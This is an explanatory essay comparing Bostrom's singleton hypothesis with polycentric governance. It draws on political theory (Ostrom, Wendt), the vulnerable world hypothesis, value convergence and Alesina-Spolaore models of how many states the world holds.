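# Singleton or polycentric future: will a more connected world come under one authority?

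## What a singleton is, and what is in dispute

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense and formulated the singleton hypothesis, which holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Sceptics also expect the world to grow more connected, but they think states, cities, firms and factions will keep making their own decisions, competing on some matters and cooperating on others. Political theorists call such an arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has many centres.

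The hypothesis is a prediction, not a recommendation, so a person can think a singleton likely and still dread it. Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he points out that if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The note appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006 and is based on informal remarks he had published in 2002. He says the agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

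These are strong conditions. An empire that governs the whole inhabited world but cannot put down a revolt in a distant province has control for now but lacks security. The meaning of "highest level" also depends on who is within reach. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if each were too far from the others for any causal contact.

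Some of his examples are political and familiar, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Others depend on technology that does not yet exist. A superintelligent machine, one far beyond humans in intellectual ability, would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to the same degree would also be a singleton if it went on to dominate the world.

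The remaining examples have no ruler and stretch the word "agency". In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values, and those values, together with everyone who held them, would count as the agency. In another, a single moral code might spread until it covered everyone. In Bostrom's sketch, the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by it and can detect and punish those who break it, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. He adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society, which a universal habit of politeness would not do.

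A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it should do. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be barely noticeable, guaranteeing security and a few other background conditions but otherwise not interfering in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the familiar faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to micromanage.

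This is why he treats world government as only one type of singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority. The moral code and the machine could each be a singleton without any government in the ordinary sense. A global parliament whose decisions the larger countries could safely ignore might be called a world government, but it would not be a singleton, because it would have neither of Bostrom's two powers.

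### Coordination problems, and two tests

On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples of such problems include arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space that would use up the resources the racers were competing for.

Most such cases contain a collective action problem, in which each party gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off when all make it. Suppose that two rival states must each decide whether to build a new weapon. A state gains 1 if it builds, whatever its rival does, and loses 3 if its rival builds. Each state therefore does better by building, but if both build, both end at −2, while if neither builds, both stay at 0. Negotiating may not help, because the states also face a commitment problem. Both would gladly sign a ban, but neither can assure the other that it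 will keep its word. A fine of 2 for building would remove the incentive, since building would then leave a state 1 worse off than not building. But somebody has to detect the breach and collect the fine, and a state strong enough to build the weapon may be strong enough to refuse to pay.

Bostrom says that every singleton can solve coordination problems, but he does not claim that whatever solves a global problem is a singleton. Independent states may well solve a particular problem by agreement, especially when each of them wants it solved. To serve as a test for a singleton, the ability must be general, extending to problems on which a powerful party would rather not cooperate.

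Pablo, who created the entry on singletons at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, sets a stricter condition. For humanity to constitute a singleton, it must "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which means having goals that fit together and acting on them consistently. A world republic might end war and enforce a limit on pollution while its provinces work against each other in trade and schooling and its policy swings after each election. It would easily pass Bostrom's test, but it is doubtful whether it would pass Pablo's. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on the discussion site LessWrong, stays closer to Bostrom. It allows a singleton to contain diverse forms of organisation as long as they function within strict limits.

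Bostrom's text gives the stricter reading some support, because he counts a moral code as a singleton only if there is goal-oriented behaviour at world level. He does not require this of the world republic. The concept therefore covers two different things, a world with a final authority and a world with a common purpose, and an argument that one is coming may do little to show that the other is.

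### Polycentric order

The rival idea, polycentricity, comes from the study of American cities. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) wrote about metropolitan areas, where cities, counties, special districts and state and federal agencies all govern side by side. Many reformers thought that having so many governments left these areas poorly governed, and wanted to merge the units under a single dominant centre, sometimes called "Gargantua".

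The three scholars proposed studying the existing pattern, which they called polycentric, before condemning it. The word, they wrote, "connotes many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other" (reprinted in Ostrom 1991, *The Meaning of American Federalism*). They argued that whether the centres also act independently is an empirical question in each case. The centres function together as a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, enter into contracts and joint undertakings, and use some outside mechanism to settle their conflicts.

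Smog in southern California was one of their cases. Pasadena had severe attacks of smog, but its boundaries took in far too little of the air for the city to control it, and no other city in the region could do better. Counties therefore organised air pollution control districts. When even the counties proved too small, the state government took on a growing role. Authority over smog moved upward until it roughly matched the size of the problem, and Pasadena went on running its other affairs. A believer in the singleton hypothesis can see this as a small model of how final authority grows, while a polycentrist will notice that only authority over smog moved.

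Eleven years later Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded an omission in the original article. Drawing on Michael Polanyi, who had used the term earlier, he added that the independent units adjust to one another within a general system of rules. He contrasted this with a monocentric system, in which a single office or decision structure has the ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force. In a polycentric system nobody has that monopoly, and many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change the law. He allowed that a system could be mainly of one type and contain elements of the other.

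Later scholars kept the common rules in the definition. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, describe many decision centres with limited and autonomous prerogatives under an overarching set of rules. McGinnis (2015), in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, adds that the jurisdictions overlap, and he would replace "an overarching system of law" with a shared stock of laws, norms and understandings. Only this looser wording can be applied to world politics, because the great powers have no equivalent of the state government and courts above Pasadena and Los Angeles. A polycentric world order is therefore one in which many independent decision centres compete, bargain and follow some common rules, with no final authority above them. The 1961 article was not written to answer how far the success of cities under a common government carries over to states without one, and that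 question remains open.

### Five levels of coordination

"More coordination" can mean very different things. The rough working scale below, which neither Bostrom nor Ostrom uses, helps distinguish them.

| Level | What it consists of | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact | The parties know of each other and deal with each other | Neighbours who chat and sometimes borrow tools |
| 2. Shared conventions | Each party follows a common practice because the others do | Drivers who keep to the same side of the road |
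| 3. Enforced agreements between independent powers | The parties make rules and themselves punish whoever breaks them | Farms that share an irrigation ditch and shut the sluice on a neighbour who takes too much |
| 4. A single top-level authority | One agency can settle any dispute and make its decision stick, while the parties keep their own aims | A household in which the parents have the last word |
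| 5. Pursuit of one set of goals by the whole | All the parts work toward the same ends | A rowing crew in the middle of a race |

The road convention needs hardly any policing because a driver who breaks it endangers himself. The ditch agreement is harder to keep because each farm gains by taking extra water. It lasts only as long as the other farms can and will close the sluice, and a farm that owned the land around the sluice could probably do as it liked. The parents' decision holds for the whole household, even the child who objects. The rowers need no arbiter during the race.

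A single top-level authority (level 4) or one set of goals for the whole (level 5) is a stronger kind of coordination than enforced agreements between independent powers (level 3). More treaties, with better inspectors and stiffer penalties, would still be level 3. Bostrom's world republic is at level 4. Pablo's coherent agent is at or near level 5, as is a world optimiser, an agent that steers the whole world by one set of goals. The levels need not be reached in order. If all cultures converged on the same values, as in one of Bostrom's examples, the world would have a common purpose without ever setting up a common authority.

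### Where the labels overlap

One borderline case is a hypothetical confederation of all the world's states. A common force inspects laboratories and stops any member that builds forbidden weapons, a common court settles borders, and a common treasury collects a levy. The members keep all other powers. The force, the court and the treasury answer to separate bodies, each of which can check the others.

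The confederation may well be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it can put down threats to its supremacy and controls taxation and territory. Its members can pursue their own goals because a singleton need not be monolithic. The same confederation may well be polycentric by Ostrom's 1972 definition, because no single office in it has the ultimate monopoly of force. Ostrom argued that the principles of federalism and separation of powers in *The Federalist*, the essays Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to defend the draft US Constitution, meet the conditions for polycentricity. The United States could thus serve as a model of both Bostrom's non-monolithic order and Ostrom's polycentric one.

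Even the wording of the founding definition varies on this point. McGinnis quotes the 1961 article as saying that the units may turn to "central mechanisms" to resolve their conflicts, but the 1991 reprint has "mediating mechanisms". A central body that resolves conflicts is much closer to a final authority than a mediator is. The older term "world government" is also used loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers argue that a world government already exists or is emerging from global capitalism. Few of their opponents are likely to dispute that the same treaties and institutions exist, but they disagree about how much authority the word "government" requires.

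Part of the dispute over the singleton hypothesis is verbal, since two people who agreed on every fact about the confederation could still give it different names. Much of the dispute would remain even if they agreed on the name. Ostrom's 1991 book takes up a useful criterion from Hamilton, that a government must be able to enforce its resolutions on individuals, not only on member states as collective bodies. The Congress under the Articles of Confederation, the American constitution before 1789, could not enforce its resolutions. Ostrom finds the same flaw in standard international organisations and classes the United Nations as an organisation of nation-states, not a government.

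The same criterion can decide the case of the confederation, whatever terms we use to describe it. Suppose its strongest member starts to build the forbidden weapon. If the common force can stop it, and everyone knows this in advance, a final authority exists, even if many bodies share in running it. If the outcome depends on whether the other members choose to fight, impose sanctions or look away, the members are still independent powers and the confederation is an agreement among them.

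Whether the world will come under a final authority is a question of fact, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not. His reasons include the long growth in the scale of human societies and the chance that one actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, another entry at the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a world with a final authority would also come to pursue one set of goals is a separate question, and a person could reasonably expect the authority without the shared goals. The hypothesis has no date attached, so the survival of nearly two hundred states today does not refute it. The growth of international institutions would confirm it only if the pressures that led independent powers to accept enforced agreements are also strong enough to make them give up the ability to refuse.

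## Arguments that the world will, or will not, become a single agent

The philosophical argument that a singleton will arise rests on three claims: shared dangers will create a demand for a final authority, new technology will make such an authority workable, and the authority will last once it exists. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Shared dangers

Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow gradually if problems such as arms races require one and people come to feel those problems more keenly. A catastrophe could speed this up. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, both grew directly out of world wars.

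Bostrom later sharpened the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he likens invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks we were lucky that a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

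Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, and they have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, so many actors pursue their own interests and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

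His examples call for quite different amounts of authority.

| Danger | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Near-perfect policing in every country, including countries that would rather not provide it |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Missile submarines become easy to track, so neither side can count on being able to retaliate | Worldwide disarmament with intrusive inspection, or a world body with its own nuclear arsenal |
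| A great many people each do slight damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | A rule that binds every state, with penalties after the fact |
| A discovery turns out to be fatal | A physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | Possibly nothing, since well-coordinated actors would also have gone ahead |

One objection is that the world could need an authority and still not create one, and Bostrom's own history of nuclear weapons supports this. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. Scrapping most of the weapons would have reduced it substantially and might have saved over ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. One could reply that a worse danger would create a stronger will to act, but Bostrom considers this reply shaky because a worse technology might also give states stronger reasons to refuse or break an agreement.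 Negotiations can also take decades, while disaster could come within hours of the first clear sign of a black ball.

His argument therefore supports the conclusion that if the urn contains a black ball and humanity survives drawing it, some form of strong global governance will probably exist by then. It gives much less reason to think that humanity will survive.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts an earlier step in the argument, that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's position is compatible with much of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

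The authority needed to deal with these dangers could also be narrow. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but Bostrom says it need not make states cooperate on many other issues. In theory, one superpower could be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a plan on everyone else in a dire emergency. This is a case for a final authority over security alone. Authority over other matters would stay where it was, much as Pasadena kept control of its other affairs when authority over smog moved to the county and the state.

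### Surveillance and encryption

Bostrom lists surveillance, reliable lie detection, better communications and artificial intelligence among the technologies that might help a singleton form. He says cryptography, however, could make it harder to establish a singleton that depends on strong central control.

Bostrom's later paper describes a possible system of intensive surveillance. Everyone would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could ask for an explanation or send a drone. Bostrom estimates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its economic output. Encryption would offer little protection, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read.

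But surveillance strengthens whoever operates it, and at present states do. If every government built such a system, nearly two hundred states might be safe from their own citizens but still armed against each other. Bostrom thinks monitoring within states is advancing much faster than effective global governance. He also observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

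Better monitoring could also make arms treaties easier to verify. Agreements between independent powers (level 3) would then work better, and the powers would have less need of an authority above them. A believer in the singleton hypothesis can rightly answer that verification is not enough, since a strong state may keep violating a treaty after inspectors catch it. But even if enforcement were easy, the powers would still have to agree on who would do it, unless one of them gained a large enough technological lead to impose itself.

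### Can a singleton be undone?

Competing powers can become a singleton in several ways, including conquest, voluntary merger and slow agreement. A singleton may be much harder to break up. Bostrom suggests that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. In that case, the world would have to come under one authority only once for the arrangement to be permanent.

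The strength of this argument depends on how long a singleton would last and whether the chance of one forming falls over time. If that chance is 1 per cent in each century and a singleton never breaks up, the chance that the world still has none is about 37 per cent after 100 centuries (0.99^100) and below 1 per cent after 500. If an existing singleton instead has a 4 per cent chance of breaking up in each century, the world spends only a fifth of its time under one in the long run, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20 per cent. If the chance of formation starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance that a singleton ever forms stays below 2 per cent.

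The argument that the world will eventually become a singleton holds only if the chance of one forming does not fade away and the chance of one collapsing is practically zero. The first condition could fail if defence became much easier than conquest, or if people settled so far from Earth that no authority could enforce its decisions on them. The second appears to be true by definition, because a singleton is defined as able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. This definition makes singletons stable but rarer, because a world government that cannot prevent such threats does not count as one. Someone who expects a world government therefore has to argue separately that it would last.

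### Wendt's world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt makes a bolder claim than Bostrom's. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that the international system has a built-in tendency to end in a world state, whatever path it takes. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but his argument does not depend on that estimate. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) called him "perhaps now America's most influential IR [international relations] theorist" and took his article as a sign that the idea of world government was returning to mainstream scholarship.

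Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. For the whole world to have such a monopoly, states would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept a binding procedure for deciding how to use their common force. They could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even national armies, and they would not need a single leader. He thinks the European Union is already not far from meeting these requirements in its region, and that a completed, global version of it would be a world state.

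Part of the argument concerns weapons. Thomas Hobbes held that individuals need a common ruler because even the weak can kill the strong. He thought states could do without one because they are much harder to destroy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney replies that missiles and nuclear weapons have removed this difference. Wendt adds that a world without a ruler tends to produce such weapons, because fearful states arm, their neighbours arm in response, and any state that falls behind in technology must catch up or risk destruction.

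Wendt does not think this is sufficient, and borrows two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, a state that starts a nuclear war cannot expect to survive it, so states that can all retaliate may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Second, Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing ruler, but not how they could create one. Parties with too little trust in each other to keep a treaty will also have too little to found a state. If they did found one, its armed soldiers and police would have the same reasons to fear one another.

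Wendt argues that people want recognition as well as safety, an idea he takes from Hegel. Recognising others means accepting that they have a legitimate standing that limits what one may do to them, and people will often risk their lives for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because holding down those who are denied it takes a lot of resources, and because masters gain little from the esteem of people they despise. Equal recognition also turns the parties into a "we". When European states recognised each other's sovereignty in 1648, each acquired rights, and together they became a society with rules to defend. Wendt expects the struggle for recognition to take the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

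Wendt's example from 1648 can also support the opposite conclusion. Those states won recognition as independent powers, and a state that has it may feel no need to merge with others. Hegel himself expected many states to survive the struggle between them, and Kant expected a peaceful federation whose members stayed sovereign. Wendt replies that such arrangements can only be transitional, because a great power could still use violence without answering to anybody. It is doubtful whether this is enough to keep states moving toward a world state. A federation whose members had not fought for centuries, and did not expect to, might be stable enough for all of them.

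Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt calling a world state "inevitable". Wendt is a leading constructivist, and constructivists explain the identities and interests of states as products of social life. Shannon argues that very little apart from death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction. Wendt's original article had already argued that people can choose among many routes to a world state, and that states which lose the freedom to make war on their own gain the ability to do things together. But Shannon is defending people's ability to choose a different destination. Wendt also grants that the evidence cannot be decisive, since nobody has yet seen how the system ends.

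### The steps from contact to a common purpose

Even if the dangers are real and the technology works, the world would still have to move up from one level of coordination to the next, and a different obstacle can stop it at each step.

People in contact can copy each other, but they need not settle on one convention. Britain and France trade heavily with each other but drive on opposite sides of the road, because switching would cost either country more than the mismatch does. Growing contact can therefore leave several large blocs, each with its own standards.

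Moving from conventions to enforced agreements is harder, because the parties now gain by cheating. Bostrom imagines an action that adds a small fraction to a person's income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He thinks a gain of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the population. If people became more altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a gain of 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only when the gain fell between the two figures. Goodwill is therefore a weak substitute for detection and punishment. But enforcement fails if nobody can observe the offence, or if those who should punish it would rather keep trading with the offender.

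A single top-level authority requires the strongest parties to accept that others can overrule them, even though they have the most to lose by joining and the least to fear from staying outside. Successful cooperation between states can also make a single authority less likely, because states that have already brought a problem under control by treaty have less reason to give up their independence over it.

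The argument from shared dangers supports, at most, an authority that can stop wars and plagues. Such an authority has no obvious need for its subjects to share their other aims. A common purpose would have to arise in some other way, perhaps because one agent imposed its own goals, or because people came to agree or struck a bargain.

### Rival factions inside a singleton

The essay *God Hates Singletons* (2023), in the magazine Palladium, argues that one agent could not rule the world and remain one agent. It is mainly about superintelligent AI but applies the same reasoning to human minds and governments. According to the essay, minds and governments are unified only while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance, and without that resistance they soon become incoherent again.

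Any agent that governs a world needs specialised parts, such as military branches, intelligence agencies and industries. These parts develop interests of their own, which clash even if everyone agrees about ultimate goals. Uncertainty creates more factions. A civilisation that does not know whether to rely on heavy industry or on more ecological production may have to build both and compare them, and the two systems then compete for space and resources. One essayist therefore expects rivalry and occasional war among the parts of any would-be singleton.

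A singleton can keep control even when its parts are rivals. A navy and an air force can quarrel over money for decades without shooting at each other, since neither could hope to defeat the rest of the state. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to protect against stagnation. The objection is much stronger when one part commands enough force to defy the others. That part would most likely be the army, or whichever agency watches everybody else, and Kavka's question about soldiers and police applies here too. Existing states usually keep their armies obedient, but coups happen, and a singleton would need a far better record because it has to last indefinitely.

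The essayist also argues that values do not stay fixed, because every set of values depends on a picture of the world, and an agent that successfully changes the world makes its own picture out of date. For example, the essayist says that liberty was a fairly clear idea in eighteenth-century America, but its success has made it ambiguous and in some ways harmful.

Shifting values rule out only a singleton that is supposed to hold the world to one fixed set of goals forever, which is what some AI researchers hoped to build. Bostrom's world republic could change its aims at every election and still be a singleton. The essayist also allows that values can be strongly stable if they derive directly from a system's need to survive and spread, although even these break down rather often. A world regime that cared about little except staying in power would have such values.

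The last political objection is that a singleton faces no credible outside threat, so nothing unites its factions and each tries to gain sovereignty at the expense of the rest. The historical evidence for this comes from comparing regions that faced strong neighbours with regions that did not. But the absence of outsiders also makes rebellion harder. Bostrom notes that when a state goes wrong, other countries limit the damage by overtaking it, invading it, taking in its emigrants and providing a model for its reformers. Rebels against a singleton would have no foreign sponsor and nowhere to flee. Fear of an engineered plague might also hold the factions together, as a foreign enemy would. We cannot tell by argument alone which of these effects is larger.

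### Do the theorems of Gödel and Löb rule out stable rule?

The Palladium essay also draws on mathematics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, spent years trying to design agents that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with their own copies. According to the essay, they failed. The essayist finds it suggestive that theorems by Gödel, Löb and others seem to prevent any consistent system of calculation from fully modelling its own consequences.

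Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem states that such a system can prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. A machine that reasons within a consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it refused to build a successor without a proof that the successor's reasoning was always sound, it could never build one that reasoned in the same way.

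These theorems limit what an agent can prove about itself, but stable rule does not require such a proof. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic even though it cannot prove its own consistency, and some governments have lasted for centuries without proving anything about their successors. A singleton could test each new version of itself, keep backups, and have several different designs check one another. Some risk of error would remain, and even a tiny risk adds up over millions of years. The theorems are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a mathematical guarantee of permanent stability, but they do not show that a singleton would collapse.

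Löb's theorem can also be used to argue the other side. The essayist claims that attempts to construct AI agents that could read each other's source code and each prove that the other will cooperate immediately run into the limits on self-reference. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses Löb's theorem to prove that simple programs can do this.

Their setting has the same structure as two rival states' choice of whether to build a weapon. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Let P be the statement that two such programs cooperate with each other. If P is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. One can prove this conditional just by examining the programs, so by Löb's theorem P itself is provable. Given enough time to search, each program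 finds the proof and cooperates. A defector cannot exploit these programs, because a sound search will never find a proof that a defector cooperates.

The theorem requires each program to read the other's complete code and verify that the other is running it. Political factions hide their plans, and AI agents might too. If such transparency became possible, it would help the parts of a singleton trust each other, but it would be just as useful in helping independent powers keep their agreements without a ruler. The theorem therefore gives no special support to the singleton hypothesis.

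### Will values converge?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is relevant to Bostrom's idea of a singleton formed by shared values alone. It finds that even under favourable conditions, including help from superintelligent AI, most people with power are unlikely to come to accept the correct view of what makes the future good and then act on it.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought attributes much of this agreement to the fact that these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences will want very different things. Social pressure explains some of the remaining agreement. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government,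 and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Connection can thus bring values closer together while people need each other's trade and goodwill, but their values may diverge again when they no longer do.

Further reflection might drive people apart, even if they start with the same views. Forethought models this as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles the gap. The model leaves out any force that pulls views together, such as a good argument that everyone can recognise. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths, but suspects that most people would find such truths alien and that many would decline to act on them. Superintelligent advisers might not bring views much closer either, because people could choose advisers who already shared their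 outlook, as politicians do now.

Some evidence suggests that values are already diverging. Forethought cites Jackson and Medvedev (2024), who found that over forty years Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart on matters such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality. Forethought has not vetted the study and warns that such changes are hard to measure. If the finding is right, values diverged while trade and communication expanded enormously.

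Forethought's standard requires more agreement than the singleton hypothesis does. It believes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so people would have to agree on very specific questions, such as which experiences are best. People who agreed only about peace, health and the rule of law would not meet this standard, but they could still support a common authority. These doubts about convergence therefore count heavily against a world optimiser that arises by general agreement, but much less against a world state.

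Groups that never agree may still do well by bargaining. Forethought gives the example of a majority with common-sense ideals and a minority of total utilitarians, who want to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve two ideals, as in a society that is both blissful and wise. Bargains are harder when both sides want the same thing for incompatible purposes, as when two congregations each want all worship to go to their own god.

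Threats are the main danger in a world where parties bargain with each other. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from someone who does care. Forethought calculates that if 1 per cent of all resources went into carrying out the worst threats, and bad things weighed a hundred times as much as good ones, the future overall would be worse than nothing. Forethought is unsure whether any legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

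Forethought thinks that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would remove the commitment problem. If these contracts needed no enforcer, the groups could divide up the galaxies and remain independent, each pursuing its own aims under a few common rules. If the contracts depended on an agency that could overpower any of the parties, the bargain would create a singleton whose members still disagreed about almost everything. The parties might even build a joint agent to pursue a weighted mixture of all their goals, which would create a world optimiser without anyone changing their mind. Which arrangement they chose would depend on what each required and on how well a party could do by refusing to join.

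## Economic and bargaining models of how far states unite

Whether a group does better outside a larger union depends on how much the union would save it and what it would give up by joining. Economists began to model this choice systematically in the 1990s, partly because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had just broken up. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs the savings of a large state against the difficulty of governing people who want different things.

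### Scale against distance

In a simple model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line one unit long. Each state covers a stretch of the line, with its government at the midpoint. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from government, so people far from the capital also dislike its policies more. A government costs K however many people it serves, and each person loses g for every unit of distance from their government. The total population is 1, so K is also what each person would pay if the whole world shared one government.

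If N equal states divide the line, their governments cost NK. Nobody lives farther than 1/(2N) from a government, and the average distance is 1/(4N). The total cost is therefore NK + g/(4N). It is lowest when the two terms are equal, at N = √(g/4K). With K = 1 and g = 100, the best number of states is five.

| Number of states | Cost of governments | Cost of distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
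| 2 | 2 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

One state costs K + g/4 and two cost 2K + g/8, so one is cheaper than two only if g is below 8K. In the example, g would have to fall from 100 to below 8.

Because of the square root, the number of states responds slowly to changes in g or K. For the number to halve, g must fall to a quarter of its value. If 200 equal states were now the best number, the ratio of g to K would be 160,000, and it would have to fall 20,000-fold before a single state became best. This is not a forecast, since real states differ greatly in size and many of their borders were set by war. But it suggests that people's wishes could become much more alike without bringing the world anywhere near a single state.

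The model also gives each person only one government for all purposes. If each public service had its own K and g, the best scale would vary by service. The world might need only one system for deflecting asteroids, because such a system is expensive and provokes little disagreement. Schools are cheaper to duplicate, and people disagree about them more. The reasoning that counts against a world state for everything can therefore support a world authority for a few tasks.

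### Why voters might split a world state

In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (2000) model votes on borders. A border change needs a majority in every state it affects, and all citizens of a state pay the same tax. Without the danger of war, voters settle on the whole number of states closest to √(g/2K), about 41 per cent more than the best number. With K = 1 and g = 100, they choose seven states instead of five.

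A world state with K = 1 and g = 6 illustrates the reason. Splitting it down the middle raises everyone's tax from 1 to 2 and puts the new capitals a quarter and three-quarters of the way along the line. Everyone in the outer quarter at each end is now a quarter of a unit closer to a capital, which is worth 1.5 to them, so they gain 0.5 after the tax increase. People near the old capital pay more tax for a government that is now farther away. About 58 per cent of the population gains and votes for the split, although people are on average 0.25 worse off.

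A world state survives such a vote only if g is at most 4K. If g is between 4K and 8K, a world state is the cheapest arrangement, but a majority would vote to break it up.

The centre could pay the outer regions to stay. The 1995 version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* finds that there are too many states only where no suitable redistributive scheme exists. But taxpayers vote again once the borders are settled. Half of them live closer to the government than average and want to pay as little compensation as possible, while the other half want as much as possible. According to Alesina and Spolaore, even a tiny cost of administering the payments is enough to make the majority choose equal taxes. The commitment problem therefore arises here too, because an outlying region that foresees this vote has no reason to trust the promise of compensation.

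Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, finds that payments to persuade a region to stay, based purely on preferences, have been rare. They can also be unattractive, because the region that wants to leave may be richer than the one that has to pay. He cites a study of Japanese municipal mergers, which found that the central government could have raised welfare by paying richer municipalities to take part.

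Economists disagree about how generally models predict too many states. David Friedman, in a review for the Independent Institute, argues that this result depends on simplifying assumptions and that different ones can reverse it. Etro's *Globalization and Political Geography* (2003) models states that choose their spending and openness to trade as well as their size. The model still tends to produce too many states, but globalisation can lead to more than one stable outcome, so the result may depend on where the world started.

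The 1997 paper also concludes that democratisation leads to secessions. An autocrat can keep hold of distant subjects who would vote to leave, so a world state may be easier to impose than to form by consent. The voting model cannot show how likely that is, because it assumes that nobody can be forced to stay in a state.

### Trade, war and the value of size

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) argue in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that trade can lead states to break up, although people often expect it to unite them. When trade barriers are high, a state's borders set the size of its market, so people gain from living in a large state. Under free trade, even a small linguistic or ethnic group can have its own state and still sell to the world.

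A rough addition to the line model illustrates this. Suppose that trade stops at every border, and that a person would lose 16 units if cut off from the whole world market and proportionately less if cut off from part of it. With K = 1 and g = 100, the best number of states falls from five to three. If the loss from being cut off from the whole market were above 23 units, a single world state would be best. Free trade brings the number back up to five. In this version of the model, the economic case for a world state is strongest when borders are closed to trade.

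Alesina and colleagues report evidence for the predictions that the economic benefits of size depend on how open a country is to trade and that the trade regime influences when new states form and regions secede. The second result is harder to interpret, because a change in the trade regime may coincide with the fall of an empire or the end of a great war, and these create new states for other reasons.

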